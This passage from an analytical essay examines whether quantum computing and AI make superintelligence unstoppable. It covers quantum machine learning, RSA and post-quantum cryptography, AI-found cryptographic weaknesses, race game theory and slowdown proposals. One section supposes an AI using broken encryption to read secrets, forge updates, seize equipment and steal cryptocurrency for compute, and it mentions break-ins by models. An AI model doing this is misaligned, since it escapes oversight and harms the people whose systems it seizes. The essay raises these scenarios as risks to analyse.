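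The main obstacle is that adjusting the circuit often barely changes the error. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that in large random circuits the typical slope of the error shrinks exponentially as qubits are added, leaving a nearly flat landscape called a barren plateau. With 50 qubits, a typical slope might be around 2⁻²⁵, or 3 parts in 100 million. Because the circuit's output is random, measuring a slope that small takes about 2⁵⁰ runs. At a thousand runs a second, a single adjustment would take more than 35,000 years.

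Designers can avoid the plateau by restricting the circuit, for instance by making it shallow or giving it a special symmetry. In 2023 Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued that these restrictions also tend to remove the quantum advantage. In the cases they examined, the restrictions that kept the slopes large also confined the calculation to a small part of the 2ⁿ-dimensional space, and an ordinary computer could simulate that part, sometimes after collecting data from a quantum one. They didn't prove this for every trainable circuit, and well-chosen starting angles might still make a circuit both trainable and hard to simulate.

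Experiments so far give little reason for optimism. Nearly every published comparison had seemed to favour quantum models, so *Better than classical?* (2024), by Joseph Bowles and colleagues, tested this independently. It compared 12 popular quantum models with standard non-quantum ones on 160 small data sets. The non-quantum models did better overall, even without special preparation. When the researchers removed entanglement, the link between qubits that makes quantum circuits hard to simulate, the quantum models often performed just as well or better. These results undermine the earlier comparisons as evidence of a quantum advantage. However, the tests were small enough to simulate on ordinary computers, so they can't show how quantum models would behave at much larger sizes, and none of the models was close to being a language model.

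### Quantum data, molecules and materials

Quantum computers have a proven advantage in learning when the data are quantum states. Qubytes' *Just How Much Better is Quantum Machine Learning than its Classical Counterpart?* (2021) introduces work by Hsin-Yuan Huang, Richard Kueng and John Preskill that compares two ways of learning from a physics experiment. One learner measures the result of each run and records the outcome as ordinary data. The other keeps the quantum states and processes several together. If predictions need to be right only on average, the first learner never needs vastly more runs than the second. But to predict every one of a certain large set of properties of *n* qubits, the first learner needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with *n*, while the second needs a number that grows only in proportion to *n*.

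Many quantum properties are incompatible, so measuring one disturbs the others. With two copies of the same state, a joint measurement can gather information about the sizes of all these properties at once. Huang and researchers at Google demonstrated this in 2022 with up to 40 qubits. The technique could help AI systems that analyse new materials or data from quantum sensors. It doesn't help train or run language models, because they learn from text, which is already in ordinary bits.

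Specialists have the most confidence in using quantum computers to simulate molecules and materials. A molecule's electrons obey quantum mechanics, and the amount of numbers needed to describe them exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, whereas a quantum computer can represent them directly with qubits. These simulations also need little input, often just the positions of some atoms, so loading data is hardly a problem. Hoefler and colleagues call chemistry and materials science the most promising application.

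This also has theoretical support. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) describes a result about cooling, in which a physical system settles into a state where no small change lowers its energy further. A quantum computer can find such a state efficiently. An ordinary computer can't in general, assuming that quantum computers can efficiently solve some problems that ordinary ones can't, as most experts believe. Finding the state with the lowest energy of all is probably too hard for either kind of computer.

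Useful simulations will need long calculations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) forecasts a broad practical advantage in chemistry and materials at 10⁹ to 10¹² quantum operations, compared with a few thousand in recent record-setting demonstrations. Performed one after another at 10 microseconds each, that many operations would take between about three hours and four months. Methods for ordinary computers also keep improving. In one well-known case, a quantum chip simulated a magnetic material beyond the reach of brute-force calculation, and other researchers then reproduced the results on ordinary computers by making better use of the problem's structure.

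Simulation would help language models only indirectly, and would not let an AI company train its next model in a microsecond. It might lead to better materials for chips or batteries, or produce data that an ordinary AI model could learn chemistry from. That could strengthen the feedback loops in chip technology and production, but a new material has to be developed in laboratories and manufactured in factories before it makes any chip faster.

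### The 2026 result on ordinary data

The most ambitious recent claim concerns large classical (non-quantum) datasets, which most quantum algorithms handle badly. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proved that a small quantum computer can do certain machine-learning tasks for which an ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory. The tasks are solving linear equations, sorting items into two classes, and reducing complicated data to a few important quantities.

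Their method, quantum oracle sketching, avoids storing the data set. Suppose there are *N* possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and the computer receives randomly chosen examples one at a time. Whenever it receives an input labelled 1, it slightly rotates that input's amplitude, then discards the example. Because every input turns up about equally often, after enough examples each amplitude with label 1 has turned half a circle, which reverses its sign, while those with label 0 have not moved. The computer has now built the labels into its operations and can use them in an algorithm such as HHL, without a QRAM.

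However, the method needs many examples. Using the labels once with error ε takes about *N*/ε examples. An algorithm that uses the labels *Q* times takes about *NQ*²/ε, because each use needs fresh examples and has to be more accurate. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the *Q*² factor.

They then estimated the memory needed to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and to analyse gene activity in single cells. Fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits would be enough, while the ordinary methods they tested had to store ten thousand to a million times as many numbers. The researchers predicted the quantum computer's performance from their theory and from calculations on ordinary computers, without running the tests on a quantum computer. Their proof that ordinary machines need more memory relies on specially constructed hard cases, and they left comparisons with programs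 designed for these particular data sets to future work.

In *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, the philosopher of physics Amit Hagar calls the result a compression of memory rather than a speed-up. This is right if the comparison is with an ordinary computer that has enough memory to hold the data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a computer would take a comparable time and might be faster in practice, because its operations are quicker. Hagar also quotes them as ignoring an "exponential runtime overhead", but the overhead is exponential only in relation to the small number of qubits. The time grows in proportion to *N*, as it does for ordinary methods.

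At sizes where the quantum computer would be practical, ordinary computers seldom run short enough of memory for this to matter. If *N* is a trillion, an ordinary computer can store a trillion numbers in about four terabytes, which fits in a single server. If the quantum computer spent only one 10-microsecond operation on each of a trillion examples, it would need 116 days. If *N* were a thousand times larger, the ordinary computer would need a room full of disks, and the quantum computer would need over 300 years. Zhao and colleagues think that quantum computers could perform many of the rotations in parallel, which might shorten these times a great deal, but a real rotation takes more than one operation.

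The advantage is larger when the data keep changing and nobody can store them all. An ordinary computer with too little memory would then need vastly more examples, and so more time. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, an account by the paper's first author, gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which produces so much data that physicists keep perhaps one event in a hundred thousand. AI companies don't have this problem, because they store their training text and go back to it.

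A working version is some way off. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, adapted the method to matching DNA sequences and found that the circuits were too long for current quantum computers. The full method is even more demanding, because the quantum state has to last until all the examples have arrived. Markidis avoided that requirement by preparing the circuits in advance on an ordinary computer, but the proof of a memory advantage then no longer directly applies.

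In an account of the work, the first author says that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models. The author still looks forward to quantum AI overpowering ordinary AI, and compares the present to the years before deep learning, when researchers relied on simple models they could analyse because they lacked the computers to experiment freely. The comparison is reasonable, as nobody proved in advance that large neural networks would work so well. It is a reason to do the experiments once the machines exist, but not evidence of how they will turn out. For now, the method applies to linear classifiers and similar tools, which are much simpler than the models that write programs and proofs.

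### Does superintelligence need the uncomputable?

A 2024 paper in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science* reaches a more sweeping conclusion, that quantum computers will not contribute to superintelligence through a technological singularity at all. It argues that reaching a singularity through quantum computing seems to require overcoming two barriers. The first is computability. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The second is problems that computers can solve in principle but for which nobody knows a fast method, such as the hardest scheduling puzzles. Quantum computers can't overcome the first barrier and probably can't overcome the second.

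The paper is right that quantum computers can't compute the uncomputable, and most experts agree with it about the second barrier. Its weak point is the assumption that superintelligence would need to cross either barrier. Superintelligence means far exceeding the best humans, and humans can't solve Turing's problem for every program either. A machine that did everything a good research team does, a thousand times faster and without forgetting anything, would be superintelligent for most purposes. If an ordinary computer could do the team's work slowly, the faster machine would not need to compute anything uncomputable. Only someone who believes, like Penrose, that human thought already goes beyond computation could object to this step.

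The second barrier is not decisive either. Finding the best possible parameters for even a tiny neural network is one of those hard problems, but AI companies train enormous networks anyway because they need good parameters, not the best ones. Similarly, a quantum speed-up would not have to be exponential to be useful. Quantum computers that made training ten times cheaper would cross neither barrier, but they could bring superintelligence closer if it requires more computing power. Ordinary chips have improved AI through this kind of gain.

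If the argument about barriers worked, it would also show that ordinary computers can't contribute to superintelligence, since they face the same limits. The argument goes wrong partly because the paper uses "quantum supremacy" to mean solving problems previously thought unsolvable, which is far more than the term usually requires.

The paper's argument is stronger when it discusses particular AI methods. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and several studies have found that a quantum computer could choose those actions quadratically faster. But the system still has to wait for its surroundings to respond. For example, a language model learning to program this way has to run each program to see whether it works, and a quantum computer that chose what to write more quickly would not make those tests run faster.

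These objections apply to known methods. No theorem rules out a quantum algorithm that trains large neural networks several times faster than ordinary chips, but nobody has found one. Such an algorithm would have to need little input data and offer much more than a quadratic speedup, or run on quantum hardware far faster than the machine Hoefler and colleagues imagined.

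## When quantum computers could break encryption

Quantum computers are much better suited to breaking codes than to training AI models. The input and the answer are only a few hundred digits long, so loading and reading them takes almost no time, and some codes have a mathematical structure that a quantum algorithm can use. The second half of premise 3, that quantum computers will break the codes protecting people's money, secrets and machines, therefore has a firmer basis than the first.

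### What Shor's algorithm can break

RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing data, depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product alone. In the common version, RSA-2048, the product has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that finds the primes by finding a repeating pattern.

Factoring 21 shows how the method works. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 21 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and this pattern repeats every six steps. Half of six is three, and 2³ is 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9. 21 shares the factor 7 with 7 and the factor 3 with 9, and 3 × 7 = 21. If a starting number doesn't lead to the factors as 2 does here, another one usually will.

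For a 617-digit number, the length of the pattern is typically a number with hundreds of digits, so an ordinary computer would never reach its end. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a superposition of powers, then uses interference to cancel the amplitudes of results that don't fit the pattern's length. An ordinary computer can then work out the factors from the measured result.

Longer RSA keys give little protection. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that doubling the key to 4,096 bits increases the quantum computer's work only about sixfold. Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which does similar jobs with shorter keys and protects Bitcoin and many web connections. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are both forms of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key and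 check each other's signatures.

Once two computers share a key, they normally both use it to encrypt and decrypt messages with a symmetric cipher such as AES. AES has no known pattern for Shor's algorithm to find. Grover's search at most halves the effective key length, so finding a 128-bit key would take roughly 2⁶⁴ checks, or more than 500 million years at a thousand checks a second. AES with 256-bit keys is still on the list of quantum-resistant algorithms that Stern (2026) presented for the US National Security Agency (NSA).

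Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable public-key methods with ones based on other mathematical problems. The main replacements, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The underlying problem resembles solving a set of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. The equations would be easy to solve without the errors, but with them and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows a fast method for either ordinary or quantum computers, though nobody has proved that none exists. The new methods also send more data. Agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM, compared to 64 bytes with an elliptic curve, according to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025).

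### The machines of 2026

The largest number that anyone has reliably factored with Shor's algorithm is 21, in 2012, according to *Integer factorization records* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Later attempts to factor 35 failed. This record is a poor guide to when quantum computers will break RSA-2048, because errors ruin long calculations on any machine that can't correct them. Once a machine can correct its errors, its builders may be able to move from small numbers to large ones fairly quickly.

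The best measure of progress is therefore the logical qubit, a group of physical qubits that together hold one protected qubit. In 2024 Google showed on its Willow chip that enlarging the group roughly halved the error rate each time. With about 100 physical qubits, the logical qubit failed about once in 700 rounds of checks. Gidney plans for one failure in a thousand trillion rounds, which is about a trillion times better. He expects about 1,350 physical qubits per active logical qubit to be enough, because each added layer of protection multiplies the improvement.

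Quantinuum launched a 98-qubit trapped-ion quantum computer in November 2025. The machine makes fewer than one error per thousand two-qubit operations, and the company has encoded 48 logical qubits in it. Other builders have more qubits but less control over them. Engineers at the California Institute of Technology have held 6,100 atoms in place with lasers, but UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* notes that the array is not a working computer for breaking encryption.

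In its June 2025 roadmap, IBM planned a fault-tolerant machine for 2029 called Starling, which would have 200 logical qubits and run 100 million operations. Its successor, Blue Jay, would have 2,000 logical qubits and run a billion operations from 2033. Quantinuum has also promised a fault-tolerant machine for 2029. Gidney's attack needs about 1,500 logical qubits and about nine runs, each with about 700 million of the most demanding operations. Starling would be much too small for this attack, but IBM would have a machine of about the right size in 2033 if it delivered Blue Jay on time.

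Oskar Painter, who headed quantum hardware at Amazon Web Services, gave a similar estimate in December 2023. He said in Gent's *Quantum Computing's Hard, Cold Reality Check* that a machine capable of billions of operations on thousands of qubits was at least a decade away.

*NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* (Aaronson, July 2026) is optimistic about quantum computing. ("NISQ" refers to today's noisy, medium-sized machines.) Aaronson thinks quantum computers with about 100 qubits now clearly beat ordinary ones at certain sampling tasks, and that some physics simulations are strong candidates for a verifiable advantage. The main goal is still a large fault-tolerant machine. In the comments, he writes that it would be "shocking and revolutionary" if the laws of physics turned out to forbid one.

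He was replying to Amit Hagar, who had argued that all but one of the flagship demonstrations had failed within eighteen months, mostly because ordinary computers could match them or probably could. Hagar objects that the theorems behind fault tolerance assume errors are independent or only weakly related, and he wants experimenters to check this. If errors in a large machine tended to affect many qubits together, adding qubits might stop helping. He doesn't claim that fault tolerance is impossible.

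A more radical theory, described by a commenter on Aaronson's post, predicts that the advantage of algorithms like Shor's will stop growing at or before 1,000 perfect qubits. If so, no quantum computer will ever factor a 2,048-bit number. Aaronson welcomed the prediction because experiments can test it, and the commenter suggested they could do so within five years. Most physicists expect ordinary quantum mechanics to hold, so a government would take a large risk by relying on this theory to protect its secrets.

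### Why the estimates keep falling

In 2009 researchers estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 6.5 billion physical qubits running for 410 days. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced the estimate to 20 million qubits. In 2025 Gidney lowered it to under a million by using approximate arithmetic and storing idle qubits more compactly. He wrote that he saw no way to cut the number tenfold again without changing his assumptions about the hardware.

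Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), from the Australian company Iceberg Quantum, dropped the assumption that each qubit can interact only with its immediate neighbours. This allows error-correcting codes that pack many logical qubits into one block, and lowers the estimated number of physical qubits needed to below 100,000. In late 2026 the French company Alice & Bob published an even lower estimate for a different kind of hardware.

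| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time per key | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% errors, a millionth of a second per round of checks, links between neighbours only |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| Webster and colleagues | Under 100,000 | About a month | Same errors and speed, but longer links |
| Alice & Bob, from UA.News | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits that suffer one type of error only once a century |

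Much of the fall from 20 million qubits to 100,000 comes from running a smaller machine for longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is nearly 7 million qubit-days, and 100,000 qubits for a month is 3 million, so the total work has only about halved even though the machine is 200 times smaller. This is still important progress, because qubits are hard to build and an attacker may be willing to wait. But the smaller machine could break only twelve keys a year, compared with about a thousand for the machine proposed in 2019.

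The figures also depend heavily on hardware speed. Machines made from atoms or ions can take about a thousand times as long for each round of checks. Webster and colleagues estimate that, at that speed, breaking a key within a month would take 2.7 million qubits with the error rates typical of trapped ions, or 9.5 million with those typical of neutral atoms. Both numbers are far larger than the array of 6,100 atoms.

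All four estimates are calculations about machines that nobody has built, and Alice & Bob's requires the greatest improvement in the qubits themselves. It assumes a cat qubit can stay free of the relevant error for an average of a century, but according to UA.News, the company has reached 44 minutes. If the average were an hour, the attack would need about 45,000 qubits. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) points out that the company has an interest in persuading the market that its approach will work, and that the drop from 20 million qubits doesn't mean hardware has become a thousand times better.

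### Replacing the codes in time

A quantum computer that can break encryption in 2035 could expose a message sent today. In CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a hospital wants to keep a record private for twenty years and a spy copies the encrypted file in 2026, the encryption has to last until 2046. Switching to post-quantum cryptography in 2030 would protect data encrypted after that, but not the stolen copy.

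However, attackers could read only as much of this stolen data as they could break keys for. Modern web connections use a fresh key each time, so each recorded conversation would need its own attack. A machine that broke twelve keys a year could be used to read a few diplomatic messages, but not everybody's email. Faster machines could break more keys, and older systems that used one RSA key for years would be much more exposed.

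Signatures are different because an attacker needs a quantum computer before forging one. But one forged signature can do great damage, for example by making a malicious program look like an official update. For this reason, Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* gives priority to the systems that prove identity. It sets a 2029 deadline for the company's own migration, based on progress in hardware, error correction and the factoring estimates.

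Governments have set later dates. A US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to use post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives 2035 as the target for the remaining federal systems. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends moving high-priority systems by 2031 and finishing by 2035. New purchases for US national security systems must support post-quantum algorithms from January 2027.

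These are planning dates rather than forecasts. Cloudflare's *post quantum roadmap* infers from Google's priorities that Google worries about a code-breaking machine as early as 2030, and reports that the technology chief of IBM's Quantum Safe division can't rule out attacks on valuable targets in 2029. Attacks that early would be surprising given IBM's own published schedule. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports phasing out vulnerable systems after that date because he doesn't want security to depend on slow progress.

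Web traffic is moving quickly to post-quantum encryption. In 2025, it protected just over 35% of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic. By December 2026, that share had reached 73%, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Hardware is harder to change because many devices check their basic software with a method permanently fixed at the factory.

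### AI against codes, without quantum computers

In July 2026 AI helped defeat HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum attack. HAWK was under consideration as a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice after about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

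For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the security, but HAWK's main attraction was its small size, and Keyfactor reports that its designers withdrew it. No one was using HAWK to protect real data, and the attack doesn't work on the adopted standards.

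The same model made an attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 of its 10 rounds, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages at the attacker's request. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considers symmetric ciphers robust because their designers deliberately make them messy. He is less confident about public-key cryptography, which depends on a handful of tidy mathematical problems that too few people have studied.

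AI has also made existing attacks on RSA cheaper. In September Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used AI coding agents to help factor RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 digits, or 862 bits. The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the cost at about $414,000 and explains that Lu used a known algorithm on well-tuned graphics processors. Later that month an Anthropic engineer factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number, with Claude.

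Neither result comes close to breaking RSA-2048. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook rates an 862-bit RSA key as about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. A 2,048-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 112-bit symmetric key, so breaking it would take roughly 2³⁸ (275 billion) times as much work. At Lu's prices, that would cost around a thousand times what the world economy produces in a year. Organisations that still use 1,024-bit keys have much more reason to worry.

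A new algorithm could change that calculation. In late November a rumour spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. Aaronson repeated it on his blog but later struck out his comment, and neither company has published such a method. unwire.hk's *OpenAI、Anthropic 傳突破 RSA 加密技術* (2026) relays *Nature*'s caution that a method can be mathematically fast, meaning its running time grows only moderately as numbers get longer, and still be too slow to use.

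On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on the lattice problems behind the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack beats earlier methods for very large keys. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* summarises a preliminary assessment by independent cryptographers that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough for the smallest keys in the standards. Existing attacks need far fewer operations than that and are already impractical. But Anthropic told The Block (*A complete nothingburger*, 2026) that the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type both standards use.

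The reviewers recommended continuing the migration. One of them, Daniele Micciancio, noted in Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that stopping would leave an organisation with older methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break. The reviewers also advised combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

Outsiders can't fully judge the danger because some of the evidence is secret. On 2 December three US government bodies, including the NSA, said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the three bodies didn't name the systems but saw no immediate and widespread threat.

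### What broken codes would add to an AI's power

An AI that could break public-key cryptography could read stored secrets, impersonate websites and sign malicious updates that devices would accept as genuine. It might take over other people's equipment, or steal cryptocurrency to pay for more computing power. To do this with a quantum computer, it would need long periods on one of a few very expensive machines, whose owners would have a good chance of noticing. An attack based on new mathematics would be harder to spot because it could run on ordinary chips. The AI results of 2026 make such an attack at least as worrying as a quantum one, and it could become possible sooner.

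An AI may not need a quantum computer or a way to break encryption to get into a computer system. The models behind the July break-ins had no quantum computer. Strong encryption doesn't help much when an intruder can exploit a programming error or use a stolen password. Replacing RSA therefore removes one way an AI could gain power over people but leaves many others, and failing to replace it would make existing weaknesses worse.

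Some cryptography would still work even if all public-key encryption were broken. Two people who had exchanged a key in person could still use AES. Signatures based on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that nobody can practically reverse, would also survive because they don't depend on factoring, elliptic curves or lattices. Online shopping and private messaging between strangers would become much harder, and banks might have to deliver keys by courier or on physical cards, but people could still keep new secrets. However, someone whose encrypted medical file was copied by a spy in 2026 can't re-encrypt the spy's copy, and may have no way to keep it private.

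## Whether the development of AI can be stopped or controlled

Premise 4 of the no-escape claim is that nobody can stop the development of AI or control the result. Evidence for one part of this premise is seldom evidence for the other, because stopping development depends mostly on what companies and governments expect of each other, while controlling the result depends on what engineers can build and check.

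### The race in numbers

Gawdat called the race to superintelligence a prisoner's dilemma, and people inside the AI companies now describe it the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement blaming "intense competitive pressure" for keeping any laboratory from slowing down alone.

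Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A side loses one unit if it builds, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, +9 |
| A builds | +9, −10 | −1, −1 |

A is nine units better off building, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both build and each loses one unit.

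A penalty can remove the incentive to build. Suppose an authority catches half of those who build and fines them 20 units. The expected fine is then ten units, more than the nine-unit gain from building, so each side does better not to build, whatever the other does. A government can impose such a penalty on companies. No such authority exists above governments, so other states would have to penalize them, for instance by imposing sanctions or refusing to sell them chips.

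Inspection can help even without penalties, because a side wins the large prize only if it builds while the other doesn't. If each side could see the other start and had time to catch up, neither could expect to build alone for long, so the choice would be between 0 each and −1 each. This works only if a short head start isn't decisive, which it might be in a fast intelligence explosion.

Fear of the technology also changes the payoffs in the game. Grace adds a 50% chance that, if either side builds it, both lose ten units and neither collects the prize.

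| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now A and B each do best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to change course alone, whether both are holding back or both are building.

With these payoffs, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 45%, while joining a rival who is already building is worthwhile up to 90%. Extinction is surely worse than losing a race, though. If the loss from disaster is 100 units instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%, below Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%. The 90% figure doesn't change, because in this game the rival has already created the danger and A can't reduce it by staying out. Shared fear of disaster can therefore keep two cautious governments from starting, but it does much less to stop a government that believes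 its rival has already begun.

A real second builder would probably add to the danger, since rivals in a race cut corners. Grace also modeled a race in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and safety work partly protects the other side too. In one example, even when one side puts everything into speed, the other's best response is to put everything into safety. She puts little weight on these models, but they show that one side's racing doesn't automatically mean the other must race too. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, adds that the AI itself may win this race.

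In the prisoner's dilemma, no single company gains by stopping alone. This doesn't mean that nobody can stop AI, though people often repeat the dilemma as if it did. A law that covers every factory on a river can clean it up even when no factory could do so alone. The employees who signed the statement started from the same dilemma as Gawdat but drew the opposite conclusion, that governments should step in.

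David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, doubts that the companies are trapped. In September he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier," and said they should slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. He has a point, since two companies can agree more easily than twenty. But Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which takes his side, puts the best open models only about four months behind, so others might soon catch up if the two leaders paused. The same article says that competitors who discuss how fast each will move risk breaking antitrust law unless the government takes part, which gives the companies a good reason to want Washington's permission.

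### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

Grace thinks people overestimate the economic incentive to develop technology. She lists valuable technologies that countries have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers in genetic engineering paused some of their own experiments and resumed them under agreed guidelines.

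Her most relevant example is the genetic modification of humans. It might make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, even without an explicit agreement not to. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him.

Restraint has also failed badly. Governments renounced gas shells at The Hague in 1899, but armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. During the Second World War the physicist Leo Szilárd organised scientists to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. The United States nevertheless built one because it feared a German bomb, though Germany turned out to be far from having one.

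Efforts to control nuclear weapons have partly succeeded. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, but only nine have them today. Inspectors have an advantage with nuclear weapons because making bomb material takes large, specialised plants.

In these cases, restraint was weakest where a state expected a decisive military advantage and could hide its work. Advanced AI offers such an advantage, so it is less like cloning than Grace's list suggests. The money at stake is also far greater. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

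Grace reports other objections. The researcher Steven Byrnes thought regulation would fail because voters, businesses and politicians all like new technology, and that trying to regulate AI would turn AI researchers against the people worried about safety. The polls of 2026 and the employees' statement count against both predictions. Another objection is that slowing progress now might lead to a sudden jump later, because chips would keep improving during a pause. This is a serious problem for a pause that covers AI research but not chips.

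Many of the successes were also only delays. Grace answers that people wrongly treat any delay short of forever as worthless. Five extra years could matter a great deal if researchers used them to make AI safer. But delay also harms people, as the strep A ban may have done, and those who would have benefited from a medicine discovered by AI are easy to overlook because nobody knows who they are.

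### Chips, copies and quantum computers

Training a leading model requires chips and data centres that are hard to hide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The largest data centres use enormous amounts of power and are visible in satellite photographs. Under an international agreement, inspectors could count chips and visit sites of this size, much as nuclear inspectors look for enrichment plants.

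This advantage shrinks as training requires less computing power. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years, which inspectors would find much harder to spot. Limits on computing power can therefore delay AI development, but they become harder to enforce the longer they last.

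Open weights also make AI harder to control. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and alter them, so governments would find it nearly impossible to withdraw the abilities already released. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that safety advocates worry about such models because users can remove their safeguards. Governments could still restrict the training of more powerful models, but any open-weight model released before an agreement would remain outside it.

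Quantum computers would in some ways be easier to govern than AI chips. Few organisations can build them, they need specialist staff, and most customers use them over the internet, so the owners can record who runs what. Shor's code-breaking algorithm is public, but using it requires a quantum computer, which cannot be copied like software. However, a quantum computer needs far less electricity than an AI data centre, so satellites would be less likely to find it. Builders use several kinds of hardware, so governments could not control the technology through a single supplier. Intelligence agencies would also have a strong reason to keep a code-breaking machine secret, and theorists have designed ways for customers to hide their calculations from the machine's owner.

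AI currently runs on ordinary chips, so controlling quantum computers would do little to slow it. If superintelligence depended on quantum hardware, as Gawdat expects, it would probably be easier to prevent, because a handful of laboratories could withhold the machines, and premise 3 would then weaken premise 4.

### Proposals and opponents in late 2026

No American law yet limits how fast companies may develop AI. AI Central's *Free to Build* describes a June executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to new models, but compliance is voluntary and the order does not limit development. In late September, according to VandeHei and Allen, the companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House.

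The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the government to help build the tools for slowing down if that became necessary. OpenAI's endorsement, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise refers to "some point in the future". People nevertheless often describe the statement as a call to slow down.

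By autumn, Pachocki had written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed.

Amodei's more detailed proposals followed on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals for legislation:

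- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators who have nearly the access of employees
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

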